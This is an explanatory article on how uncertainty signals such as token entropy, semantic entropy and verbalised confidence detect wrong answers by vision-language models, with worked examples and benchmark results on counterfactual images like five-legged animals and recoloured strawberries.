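# Uncertainty signals for detecting hallucinations in vision-language models shown counterfactual images

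## How can a model's uncertainty reveal a wrong answer about an image?

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes an image and some text and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures, and developers have begun to apply them to medical diagnosis and driving. A wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one, so a user who sees only the answer has little basis for judging whether it is correct.

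One way to catch a wrong answer is to check it against a database of facts or have a second model grade it. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, object that such checks tend to fail on new material, where no reference answer exists and the second model may know no more than the first. An uncertainty signal instead comes from the answering model itself. It is a number computed from the model's outputs or internal states, and it should be higher when the answer is wrong. With a dependable signal, a system could decline to answer, run a further check, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, give these uses as the reason for wanting one.

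Using uncertainty to detect wrong answers assumes that a model is uncertain when it is wrong. Zhang and her co-workers give a typical version of this assumption, that a model answers rewordings of a question consistently when it is confident and inconsistently when it is uncertain. The assumption is least likely to hold when a picture shows something that the question gives no reason to expect.

### From an image to an answer

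*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how vision-language models might check their own answers, describes the usual design of these models. A vision encoder (a neural network that turns pictures into numbers) divides the image into patches and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each patch. A connecting module converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token also becomes a vector. The language model receives the image and question vectors as a single sequence.

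The model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the next in the answer. The model then computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer ends. The probability of the *i*-th answer token is p(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, v, t), where v stands for the image patches, t for the question and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ for the answer so far. Every token's probability therefore depends on the image, but it also depends on the question and the earlier tokens, so the image may have little influence.

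The program commonly picks the token in one of two ways. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities. For random draws, a setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the most probable token, and a higher one spreads it out. Park and colleagues generated their answers greedily, while Seifi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which is nearly greedy. Random draws matter for some of the signals because they can produce different answers when the model is asked the same question several times.

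Suppose a model is shown a picture of a mouse and asked, "What animal is enjoying cheese in the picture?" It might give "mouse" a probability of 90%, "rat" 6% and everything else the remaining 4% (all figures in this example are invented). Its answer, "mouse", is correct, and the probabilities are concentrated. Now suppose the question stays the same but the picture shows a horse eating cheese. If the model gives "horse" 50% and "mouse" 40%, the spread is a useful warning that it could give either answer. But the model might instead give the same probabilities as it did for the picture of the mouse, in which case its answer is wrong and the probabilities give no warning.

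### What counts as a hallucination

Here, a hallucination is any answer that is wrong about the image, which is how most studies of uncertainty signals use the word. A large body of work deals with a narrower kind, object hallucination, where a model mentions things that are not in the picture, and in ordinary use the word suggests invention.

Park and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to label answers to free-form questions. They gave it the reference answer and the tested model's answer and asked it to reply "Correct" or "Wrong". They did this three times for each answer and labelled any answer without a majority of "Correct" replies a hallucination. For one multiple-choice test, they checked whether the tested model's answer matched the reference answer.

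This convention is convenient and does little harm for one-word answers, but it blurs the causes of error. Given the horse picture, "mouse" and "donkey" both count as hallucinations, although "mouse" suggests that the question misled the model and "donkey" suggests that the model misidentified the animal. Seifi and colleagues point out that an incorrect long answer may contain fabricated material, but it may also leave something out or be an overcautious refusal to commit. They prefer the term "error detection" and keep "hallucination" for content that has no basis in the input.

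An answer can be labeled correct even if the model did not use the image. For example, a model that did not use the mouse picture could still answer "mouse", and the judge would mark it correct.

### Prior answers and counterfactual images

The pull toward "mouse" is an example of a language prior, which is a model's tendency to give the answer that the question's wording makes likely, whatever the image shows. In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a green banana, which a model may confidently call "yellow" when asked its colour. They attribute the tendency to training, because the language part of such a model learns from far more text than there is in the combined image and text data used to train the whole model. They also caution that there is no gold-standard measurement of a language prior, so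 researchers have to infer it from what a model does.

The prior answer is what a reader would guess from the question alone, here "mouse". An image is factual if the prior answer is correct for it, as with the picture of the mouse, and counterfactual if the prior answer is wrong because the image shows something that people wouldn't normally expect, as with the picture of the horse.

The term "prior answer" comes from *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of test questions built around the idea. One asks for the tallest long-necked animal in the picture. People readily guess a giraffe, but the animal in the image may be an elephant or a camel. Another asks for the shape of a soccer ball that the picture shows as a torus, or doughnut shape. The same question can be paired with a factual or a counterfactual image, so if a signal works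 with the factual image but fails with the counterfactual one, the wording of the question alone cannot explain the failure.

### Four signals and what they require

Park and colleagues picked four signals to represent the main approaches, all of them first developed for language models that handle text alone.

- Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer.
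- Verbalised confidence is the confidence that the model states, in words or numbers, when someone asks for it.
- Semantic entropy measures how far several sampled answers to one question differ in meaning.
- EigenScore measures how far several sampled answers differ in the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes internally on the way to its output.

They differ a good deal in what a user must be able to see.

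| Signal | Answer text | Token probabilities | Hidden states | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Verbalised confidence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | Optional | No | Yes |
| EigenScore | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The signals a user can compute depend on their access to the model. If a commercial service returns only text, the user can ask the model for a confidence figure but cannot compute token entropy. They can still estimate semantic entropy by sampling the model repeatedly, grouping the answers by meaning, and counting the answers in each group. If token probabilities are available, the user can weight the groups with them. EigenScore requires access to the network's internals, which in practice means a model that the user can run.

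The signals also differ in how much computation they need. Token entropy needs almost none beyond generating the answer if it uses the token probabilities from that generation. Verbalised confidence, a figure the model states alongside its answer, also adds very little. Semantic entropy requires several complete answers, five or ten in the experiments of Seifi and colleagues, and a second model to identify which of them mean the same thing. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, Park and colleagues measured 0.58 seconds per question for verbalised confidence, 5.86 for EigenScore and 7.05 for semantic entropy.

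### From a signal to a detector

To turn an uncertainty signal into a detector, researchers choose a threshold. The detector flags every answer whose uncertainty reaches the threshold as a likely hallucination and lets the rest through. High confidence means low uncertainty, so confidence scores must first be reversed, for instance by subtracting a stated 80% from 100%. Researchers then compare the flags with the labels. Zhang and her co-workers, for example, report the share of decisions that were correct, counting both the wrong answers that the detector flagged and the right ones that it let through.

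Suppose a model answers the cheese question for six different pictures, and some signal gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.

| Animal in the picture | Model's answer | Label | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | Cat | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Goat | Sheep | Wrong | 0.6 |
| Rabbit | Rabbit | Right | 0.5 |
| Dog | Dog | Right | 0.3 |
| Horse | Mouse | Wrong | 0.2 |
| Mouse | Mouse | Right | 0.1 |

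With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags "cat" and "sheep", lets all three right answers pass and misses the horse, so five of its six decisions are correct. Catching the horse would require lowering the threshold to 0.2, but the detector would then wrongly flag the rabbit and the dog, and only four of the six decisions would be correct. Which threshold is better depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm does more damage.

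Choosing a threshold also requires labelled examples. Seifi and colleagues sampled up to 60 questions from each of their tests, found the threshold that gave the most correct decisions on the pooled sample, and used that same threshold throughout. A threshold that works well for one mixture of questions may work badly for another, and comparing signals at a single threshold could make one look better by luck.

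For this reason most studies rely on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which takes every threshold into account. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. With three wrong answers and three right ones, there are nine pairs to compare. The raccoon's 0.9 and the goat's 0.6 are each higher than all three right answers' scores, while the horse's 0.2 is higher only than the mouse's 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 78%.

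The curve in the name plots the share of wrong answers flagged (vertical axis) against the share of right answers flagged (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls step by step from the top. In the example, the line rises to two thirds as the answers for the raccoon and the goat are flagged, moves right by two thirds for the rabbit and the dog, rises to the top for the horse, and moves right by the last third for the mouse. The area under it is 2/9 + 2/9 + 3/9, or 7/9, the same result as before.

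A perfect signal scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. Ties count as half a win and are common with some signals. Seifi and colleagues found that a model often repeats the same short answer in every sample, which makes semantic entropy zero for many questions. A score below 50% means that wrong answers tend to get lower uncertainty than right ones. If the model had answered "mouse" for the raccoon, the goat and the horse, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, each wrong answer would beat only one right answer. The score would be three wins out of nine, or 33%, and a user would do better to trust the answers that the detector flags. Park and colleagues report that signals taken from text-only models can show low uncertainty for hallucinated answers when the image contradicts common expectation.

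A system can have a respectable AUROC and still make a few confident errors. Seifi and colleagues therefore add a second measure, coverage at risk, which is the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate within a set limit, such as 20%. In the original example, the system would start with the answer it is least unsure of, "mouse" for the mouse. Its next answer, "mouse" for the horse, is wrong and raises the error rate to one in two. Adding the dog lowers the rate to one in three, and adding the rabbit lowers it to one in four, which is still above the limit. The system can therefore answer only one question in six within the limit, despite its AUROC of 78%.

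### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score in the table would not change the results of the nine comparisons. This is useful when the signals use different scales. Token entropy and EigenScore, for example, are not percentages, and a value of 0.6 has no obvious meaning for either.

When a model says it is 80% sure, a user will expect about 80 in every 100 such answers to be correct, and a model that meets this expectation is well calibrated. A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, or the other way round. For example, a model might state 97%, 96% and 95% for three right answers and 93%, 92% and 91% for three wrong ones. Every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 100%, but the average confidence is 94% and half the answers are wrong. Another model might state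 50% for all six. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, but every pair of right and wrong answers is tied, so the AUROC is 50%.

Researchers commonly measure calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. With all six of the first model's answers in one group, the gap is 44 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.42 and the second 0.25. Signals that are not probabilities must be converted before either measure applies, and Seifi and colleagues fitted a separate conversion for each model and method on labelled examples.

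Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the uncertainty is used. If a hospital sends the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a radiologist, it needs only a good ranking. But a radiologist who reads "95% confident" beside a single answer needs that figure to be calibrated. Such figures call for caution because the models Zhang and colleagues observed usually treated their own answers as correct and rated them highly, even when the answers were hallucinated.

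## What is a counterfactual image, and how do models answer questions about one?

An image is counterfactual only in relation to a question. The picture of a horse eating cheese is counterfactual when the question is which animal is eating, but factual when the question is what colour the cheese is and the cheese is yellow. Researchers who test models on counterfactual images therefore have to plan the question and the image together. They have done this in quite different ways, and a model that fails one test can do well on another.

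### The ViLP benchmark

Luo and colleagues created ViLP (visual language priors), a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items for comparing models. It has 300 questions, each paired with one factual image and two counterfactual ones. Every answer is a single word. One question asks which piece of equipment is being used to view tiny organisms. The prior answer is "microscope", but one of the counterfactual images shows a stapler being used instead.

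Three criteria guided the choice of items. In the formulas below, Q is the question, I is a counterfactual image, a_prior is the prior answer, and a_test is the answer that the image makes correct. P(a | Q) is the probability of answer a given the question alone, P(a | Q, I) is its probability given both the question and the image, and δ₁ to δ₄ are thresholds.

1. P(a_prior | Q) ≥ δ₁. The question alone must strongly suggest the prior answer. "What animal is on the sofa?" would fail, because a cat and a dog are both likely.
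2. P(a_test | Q, I) ≥ δ₂, and D(P(a_prior | Q), P(a_test | Q, I)) ≥ δ₃, where D measures how far the image shifts the answer. The image must make a clearly different answer correct. A blurred animal that could be a horse or a donkey would fail.
3. P(a_test | Q) ≤ δ₄ and P(a_prior | Q, I) ≤ δ₄. The correct answer must be hard to guess without the image, and the prior answer must be clearly wrong with it. A horse in a mouse costume would fail.

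The probabilities represent what a person would expect, but a model's prior could be different. Luo and colleagues checked for this by asking a model the questions without the images.

People wrote most of ViLP's questions and answers, and human reviewers refined or discarded further candidates generated by two language models. Scenes such as a stapler inspecting microbes can't be photographed, so the researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions of each scene and passed them to two image generators, DALL·E 3 and Flux. Reviewers chose the best image or asked for more, and some scenes took hundreds of attempts. They also removed items that were not challenging enough and checked that the rest were easy for people but difficult for models. This selection makes ViLP useful for finding failures, but its scores don't estimate how often a model would go wrong on the unusual pictures people encounter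 in everyday use.

Each question comes in two versions, with and without an opening distractor fact. This is a statement that points towards the prior answer, such as that people use microscopes to view tiny organisms. The distractor makes an already suggestive question more suggestive. Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, each question five times without an image and with random sampling. It gave an average of 1.53 different answers without the distractor and 1.10 with it.

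### What people and models score on ViLP

The human participants saw one image at a time, in random order, and answered aloud. They scored 98.33% on the counterfactual items with the distractor fact and 98.67% without it, so the pictures are clear enough for people. The researchers afterwards added the participants' answers to the lists of accepted synonyms, which may have made the marking slightly more lenient for people than for models.

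When the question included the distractor, GPT-4o without the images scored 0% on the counterfactual items and 92.33% on the factual ones. Its answers therefore closely match what people expect, and guessing from the text gets none of the counterfactual items right. The table compares these results with those of some models that were given the images, rounded to whole percentages.

| | Factual, with distractor | Counterfactual, with distractor | Factual, no distractor | Counterfactual, no distractor |
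|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, no images | 92 | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 66 | 88 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 70 | 87 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83 | 51 | 80 | 49 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71 | 30 | 66 | 38 |

These models are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. With the distractor, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 71.33% on factual items to 29.67% on counterfactual ones, and GPT-4o fell from 91.00% to 66.17%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the counterfactual items, at 70.00%. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 86 wrong answers on factual items and 422 on counterfactual ones, so most of the errors that an uncertainty signal could catch for this model on ViLP are about counterfactual images.

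With the distractor, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the factual items without the images than with them, so a high factual score on this version doesn't show that a model used the image. Without distractors, the images raised GPT-4o's factual score from 71% to about 88%, so that version is more informative.

Luo and colleagues expected the distractor to mislead models. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's counterfactual score by eight points but raised GPT-4o's by ten. They speculate that the statement helped GPT-4o by making clear what the question was about. The effect doesn't depend simply on how strong a model is, since Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, scored much lower with the distractor (54.50%) than without it (69.17%).

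A model can also score low for reasons unrelated to priors. Cambrian-1-8B, a small open model, scored only 8.67% on the counterfactual items with the distractor, but it often gave longer answers than the one word requested. When the researchers read its rejected answers, they found that many were right, and crediting them raised its score to 47.92%. ViLP also marks answers only as right or wrong, so the scores can't be used to count how many wrong answers were the prior answer.

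Some of the errors that Luo and colleagues describe do show prior knowledge affecting a model's answer. Asked to explain its reasoning about a picture of the Eiffel Tower in Beijing, one model mentioned buildings like those around Tiananmen Square but still answered "Paris" instead of the expected "Beijing", saying that the tower is only in Paris. A stubborn person might also answer "Paris", because the question requires accepting a fiction as well as seeing the picture accurately.

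### Recoloured strawberries

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Visual CounterFact for *Pixels Versus Priors*. They used Google's image search to find pictures of everyday objects on white backgrounds, then changed one property at a time. For colour, they asked a vision-language model which colours an object was likely to have, chose one of the least likely, and shifted the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading, which produced images such as blue strawberries. For size, they enlarged and shrank objects so that, for example, a fly appeared bigger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs, and the factual and counterfactual images in each pair differ only in the edited property. In ViLP, image generators made the images for each question separately, so the whole scene can differ.

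All three models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested answered questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" correctly more than 80% of the time on counterfactual images, and most of the colour errors were minor, such as "gold" instead of "orange". Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on this test fell by less than two points, from 85.22% on ordinary objects to 83.65% on recoloured ones, but it fell by more than 32 points on ViLP with the distractor.

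The same model can thus be almost never misled by one kind of counterfactual image and often misled by another. Several differences could explain this. The blue covers the whole strawberry, nothing else appears in the picture, and the word "this" ties the question to the object shown. A ViLP question describes a familiar role and asks what fills it, often in a crowded scene. ViLP's reviewers had also removed the easy items.

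Golovanevsky and colleagues also found the opposite error. When they asked "What color are most strawberries?" beside a picture of a blue one, models often answered "blue". The accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, fell from 84.17% with ordinary images to 37.91% with recoloured ones. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) repeated the colour test on five open models and found the same pattern. Recolouring lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points when they asked about the colour shown, but when they asked what colour the object usually is, accuracy fell from above 90% to between 17.7% and 55.7%.

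Sentence completion gives a similar result. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, took absurd scenes from an existing collection and had GPT-4o write the start of a sentence for each. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence begins "The wolf is howling at the". From the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the most likely word at 26%. Across the set, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the commonsense word in only 27% of cases when given the image, and Google's Gemma 3 in 24%. The scenes have no factual versions, so the study compares completions with the image to completions without it.

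In the wolf example, the model gives neither word a probability much above one quarter, so an uncertainty signal based on those probabilities could detect the conflict. Such a signal may be much less able to detect it when the model confidently answers "Paris" for a tower in Beijing.

### Extra legs and altered charts

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, object that many earlier tests put the expected answer in the question, so the text alone could have misled a model that answers wrongly. They instead ask neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", about images such as a five-legged puma or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The expected answer for the puma, four legs, depends on recognising the animal as well as reading the question, so the prior comes partly from the image.

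They tested five leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five answered every question correctly on 66 unmodified images. On the counterfactual images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar count or fact. A task with yes-or-no questions about optical illusions raises that average, because models scored 50.87% on it, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on the other six tasks averaged roughly 11%, and it was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg.

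Two things complicate these numbers. People working against a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the changes are hard to spot. Also, one of the six tasks has no familiar subject. Models see a grid of cells with a regular pattern of dots or tally marks and answer a question about the one cell that breaks the pattern. They scored 22.44% on this task, and over half of their wrong answers followed the surrounding pattern. A picture can therefore create an expectation even when neither world knowledge nor the question suggests one.

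*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 165 original images, including charts, maps, tables and well-known illusions, and 181 more that experts made by editing copies of the originals by hand. An edit might change a number in a table or flip a picture so that the right answer to a question reverses. All 1,129 questions are yes-or-no questions. Some make no sense without an image, such as whether two circles are the same size. Others are questions a model may be able to answer from its training, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and an edited map contradicts that answer.

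Their strictest measure gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every image paired with it. A model that gives the same answer for every image gets no credit when the edit reverses the right answer. GPT-4V, the best model at the time, scored 31.42% on this measure, and the other models tested scored below 16%. Luo and colleagues point out that the questions with known answers are based on facts, such as medal counts, while their own questions are based on stereotypes, such as that soccer balls are round.

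| Test | What is unexpected | Factual partner image |
|---|---|---|
| ViLP, by Luo and colleagues | Usually the object in a familiar role, sometimes a shape or texture | Same question, separately generated image |
| Visual CounterFact, by Golovanevsky and colleagues | An object's colour or relative size | Same picture before the edit |
| WHOOPS-AHA!, by Ortu and colleagues | Something in an absurd scene | None |
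| VLMBias, by Vo and colleagues | Mostly a count of legs, stripes, pieces or rows | Unmodified versions for most tasks, but only 66 in the factual check |
| HallusionBench, by Guan and colleagues | A detail of a chart, map, illusion or other figure | Original image with the same question |

### Do newer models do better?

The best evidence on current models comes from tests published in 2026. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the counts are small, because models miscount large numbers of objects even when the objects have no expected number. The 16 models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Their average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 91.6% for the factual images and 49.5% for the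 counterfactual ones. People, who saw each image for only a few seconds, scored 98.9% and 97.5% by majority vote.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on factual images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the counterfactual images right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the counterfactual images, with 64.6% and 62.1%. The models' ranking on factual images therefore didn't predict their ranking on counterfactual ones.

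Unlike ViLP, CounterCount separates the kinds of error. Of the wrong answers on counterfactual images, 77% were the usual count. Models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the images with parts removed, but for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the picture is enough to make models favour the usual number.

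The main CounterCount results come from models that answered without extended reasoning. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning on for four open models, counterfactual accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some images had been altered raised it by 4.3 points. A large gap between models and people remained in both cases.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of original and altered images from five areas, including fashion logos and brain scans. For the scans, they replaced the tumour region in one type of MRI image with the same region from another type and asked whether the picture was consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the originals and 46.7% on the altered images, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts stated the usual expectation before asking the question, as ViLP's distractors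 do, so the test is deliberately harsh. GPT-5 also missed more than a fifth of the questions about the originals, so some of its errors on the altered images probably have nothing to do with the conflict between image and expectation.

All these tests assume that the researchers know what the model expects. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) avoids this assumption by asking each model every question twice, first without the image and then with it. The accuracy score leaves out questions the model answered correctly without the image, so a correct answer always requires the model to change its earlier one. GPT-5.5 got 69.94% of its remaining questions right and Gemini 3 Flash got 68.00%, while Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, got 33.94%. Because each model is scored on a slightly different set of questions, the scores are a fairer measure of how well a model resists its prior expectations, but they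 rank the models less exactly.

GPT-4o scored 66% on ViLP and GPT-5 scored 47% on the altered images of Sun and colleagues, but the questions were different, so the scores don't show that models got worse. Recent models do still lose a lot of accuracy on at least some kinds of counterfactual image. People lose very little on ViLP and CounterCount, the two benchmarks that tested both people and models on factual and counterfactual images.

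### Unusual pictures or unexpected answers?

Most counterfactual images are synthetic or edited, so the errors may have another explanation. A model might fail to recognize the stapler because the picture looks unlike anything in its training data. It would then have only the question to go on and might well answer "microscope". Poor vision would have caused the error, even though it would look like the effect of a language prior.

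Success on ViLP's factual items does not rule out that a model has trouble reading generated images, even though the same generators made the factual and counterfactual images. GPT-4o did well on the factual items without any pictures, so a model that could not read generated images at all might do the same. CounterCount has a milder form of the problem. One generator made both images in each pair, but a model can get the factual one right by, for example, recognising a rabbit and recalling that rabbits have two ears.

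Many of ViLP's images look like cartoons, so Luo and colleagues tested the effect of style by remaking a subset, which they report as 45 items, in a more realistic style with GPT-4o's image generator. They then compared four models on the old and new versions. Realism didn't raise any model's counterfactual score, as it should have if the cartoonish look had caused the errors. With the distractor fact, all four scores fell, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. Without it, three fell by up to 3.3 points and one stayed the same. Scores on the factual items barely changed.

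The result is evidence against style as the cause, but the test is small. The changes on counterfactual items are all multiples of about 1.1 points, or one answer in 90, so the largest fall is probably four answers. The test also changes only the style, so the photorealistic images still show strange content, such as a stapler peering at microbes.

Evidence from the other datasets is similar. Models name the colour of a blue strawberry almost as reliably as that of a red one, so an unusual appearance is not enough to cause errors. Vo and colleagues drew the images for five of their seven tasks with computer code, which avoids the flaws of image generators, and models still counted the stripes on altered flags and the rows on altered game boards very badly. When they removed or replaced the backgrounds of their images, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, although the pictures looked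 less natural. The plainer pictures may also have been easier to search, so weaker expectations may not explain the whole gain.

A more precise control would keep the strange picture and change the question. Someone could show a model a five-legged dog and ask how many ears it has, since the answer expected from prior knowledge, two, is still correct. They could also give the dog a green collar and ask what colour the collar is, which the question does not suggest. If the model named the colour correctly but still reported four legs, it could evidently read the picture, and the picture's overall strangeness would be a poor explanation for the mistake.

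## What does token entropy measure?

Token entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are over the possible next tokens. A model shown a five-legged dog may say it has four legs whether it gave "four" nearly all the probability or only slightly more than "five". The entropy is higher in the second case.

The reason to expect token entropy to flag errors comes from work on text-only models. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the unfinished sentences "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi probably appears many times in a model's training text, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability. No single profession is as closely tied to the name John Smith, so the model's probabilities are spread over many words, and whichever word it picks is likely to be wrong.

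### Entropy at one position

At position *i* of the answer, the entropy is

Hᵢ = −Σ p(w) ln p(w),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, ln is the natural logarithm, and p(w) is short for p(w | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, v, t), the probability of w given the answer so far, the image and the question. The quantity −ln p(w) is close to zero for a token that the model considers almost certain and large for one that it considers unlikely. Entropy is the average of this quantity, weighted by the probabilities themselves.

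The cheese question can serve as an example again, with invented figures and only three possible tokens. For a picture of a mouse, the model gives "mouse" a probability of 0.95, "rat" 0.03 and "hamster" 0.02. The three terms are 0.049, 0.105 and 0.078, which add up to an entropy of about 0.23. For a picture of a horse, it gives "horse" 0.5, "mouse" 0.4 and "donkey" 0.1. The terms are 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230, which add up to about 0.94.

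Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. With three tokens the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10, so 0.94 is close to the maximum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 10.4. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms, which multiplies every entropy by the same constant and so leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### From one token to a whole answer

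An answer of M tokens has M entropies, which a detector must reduce to one score. Detectors usually take the average, (H₁ + … + H_M) / M. They can instead take the maximum of H₁ to H_M, which suits an answer with a single doubtful word.

A closely related family of scores uses only the probability of the token that appears in the answer. That token's negative log-likelihood is −ln p(yᵢ), which in the horse example is 0.69 for "horse", 0.92 for "mouse" and 2.30 for "donkey". Weighting these values by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.94 again, because entropy is the average negative log-likelihood over many random draws from the model.

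Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

perplexity = exp(−(1/M) Σ ln p(yᵢ)).

The perplexity of the one-word answer "horse" is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. Park and colleagues use this definition. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced EigenScore, calls the average without the exponential "perplexity". Both versions rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

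Entropy and negative log-likelihood can differ. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.5 and a single alternative the other 0.5, both measures are 0.69. If fifty alternatives share the other half equally, the negative log-likelihood is still 0.69, but the entropy rises to 2.65.

The difference between entropy and negative log-likelihood matters even more when the model didn't write the answer itself. In *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) used yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether some object was in an image. They paired each question with both "Yes" and "No" and had several models process these ready-made answers. Negative log-likelihood detected the wrong answers well, while entropy did about as well as guessing. This is probably because a model computes its probabilities before it reaches the answer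 word, so the entropy is the same for the right answer and the wrong one. The result is therefore weak evidence about how entropy performs on answers that a model writes itself.

Both averages are still standard baselines for new detectors, and *VIB-Probe* (2026) includes them as AvgEnt and AvgProb. The name AvgProb is misleading, because a high value means the model gave its tokens low probabilities.

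### Two meanings of "length-normalised entropy"

The name "length-normalised entropy" is also confusing, because researchers use it for two calculations. Park and colleagues use it for the average described above, where they compute the entropy of the full distribution at each position in one answer and divide the sum by the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues instead sample several answers to the same question, compute the average negative log-likelihood of each one, and average over the answers.

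Both groups credit Malinin and Gales (2020), *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, a study of machine translation and speech recognition. The paper presents both formulas as ways to estimate the model's uncertainty over all the sequences it could produce. Malinin and Gales say that the estimates converge as the number of samples grows. With few samples, the version that uses the whole distribution may be more stable, because the version that uses only the sampled tokens depends more on which answers come up.

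In the horse example, Park and colleagues' version gives 0.94 from a single run. Chen and colleagues' version gives 0.69, 0.92 or 2.30 with one sampled answer, depending on which animal the model names. With ten samples, six of them "horse" and four "mouse", it gives 0.78, but this takes more computation because the model has to produce all ten answers. Because the two versions give different values, readers should check the formulas before comparing results for "length-normalised entropy" from two papers.

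Malinin and Gales divide by length because distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones. Without the division, a detector might flag an answer just because it is long. But Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length amounts to assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. Longer answers are sometimes more uncertain, for instance when the question calls for only a word or two.

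### How temperature changes the number

Temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are, also changes the entropy if the software computes it from the adjusted probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of each token becomes

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over every token u. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.1, the software raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the horse picture, 0.5 becomes 0.000977, 0.4 becomes 0.000105 and 0.1 becomes almost nothing. After rescaling, "horse" has about 0.90 and "mouse" about 0.10, and the entropy has fallen from 0.94 to 0.32.

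If every entropy shrank in proportion, the AUROC would stay the same, but a low temperature can also change their order, as the third row of this table shows.

| Probabilities at temperature 1 | Entropy | Probabilities at temperature 0.1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.04 |

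At temperature 1, the third distribution has the highest entropy. At 0.1, it has far less than the second, because entropy now depends almost entirely on how close the probabilities of the top two tokens are. Most of the confident answers then have entropies so close to zero that they barely differ. In the limit of zero temperature, the most probable token gets all the probability, so every answer has zero entropy unless two tokens tie for first place. A system that always picks the most probable token must therefore compute entropy from the unadjusted probabilities.

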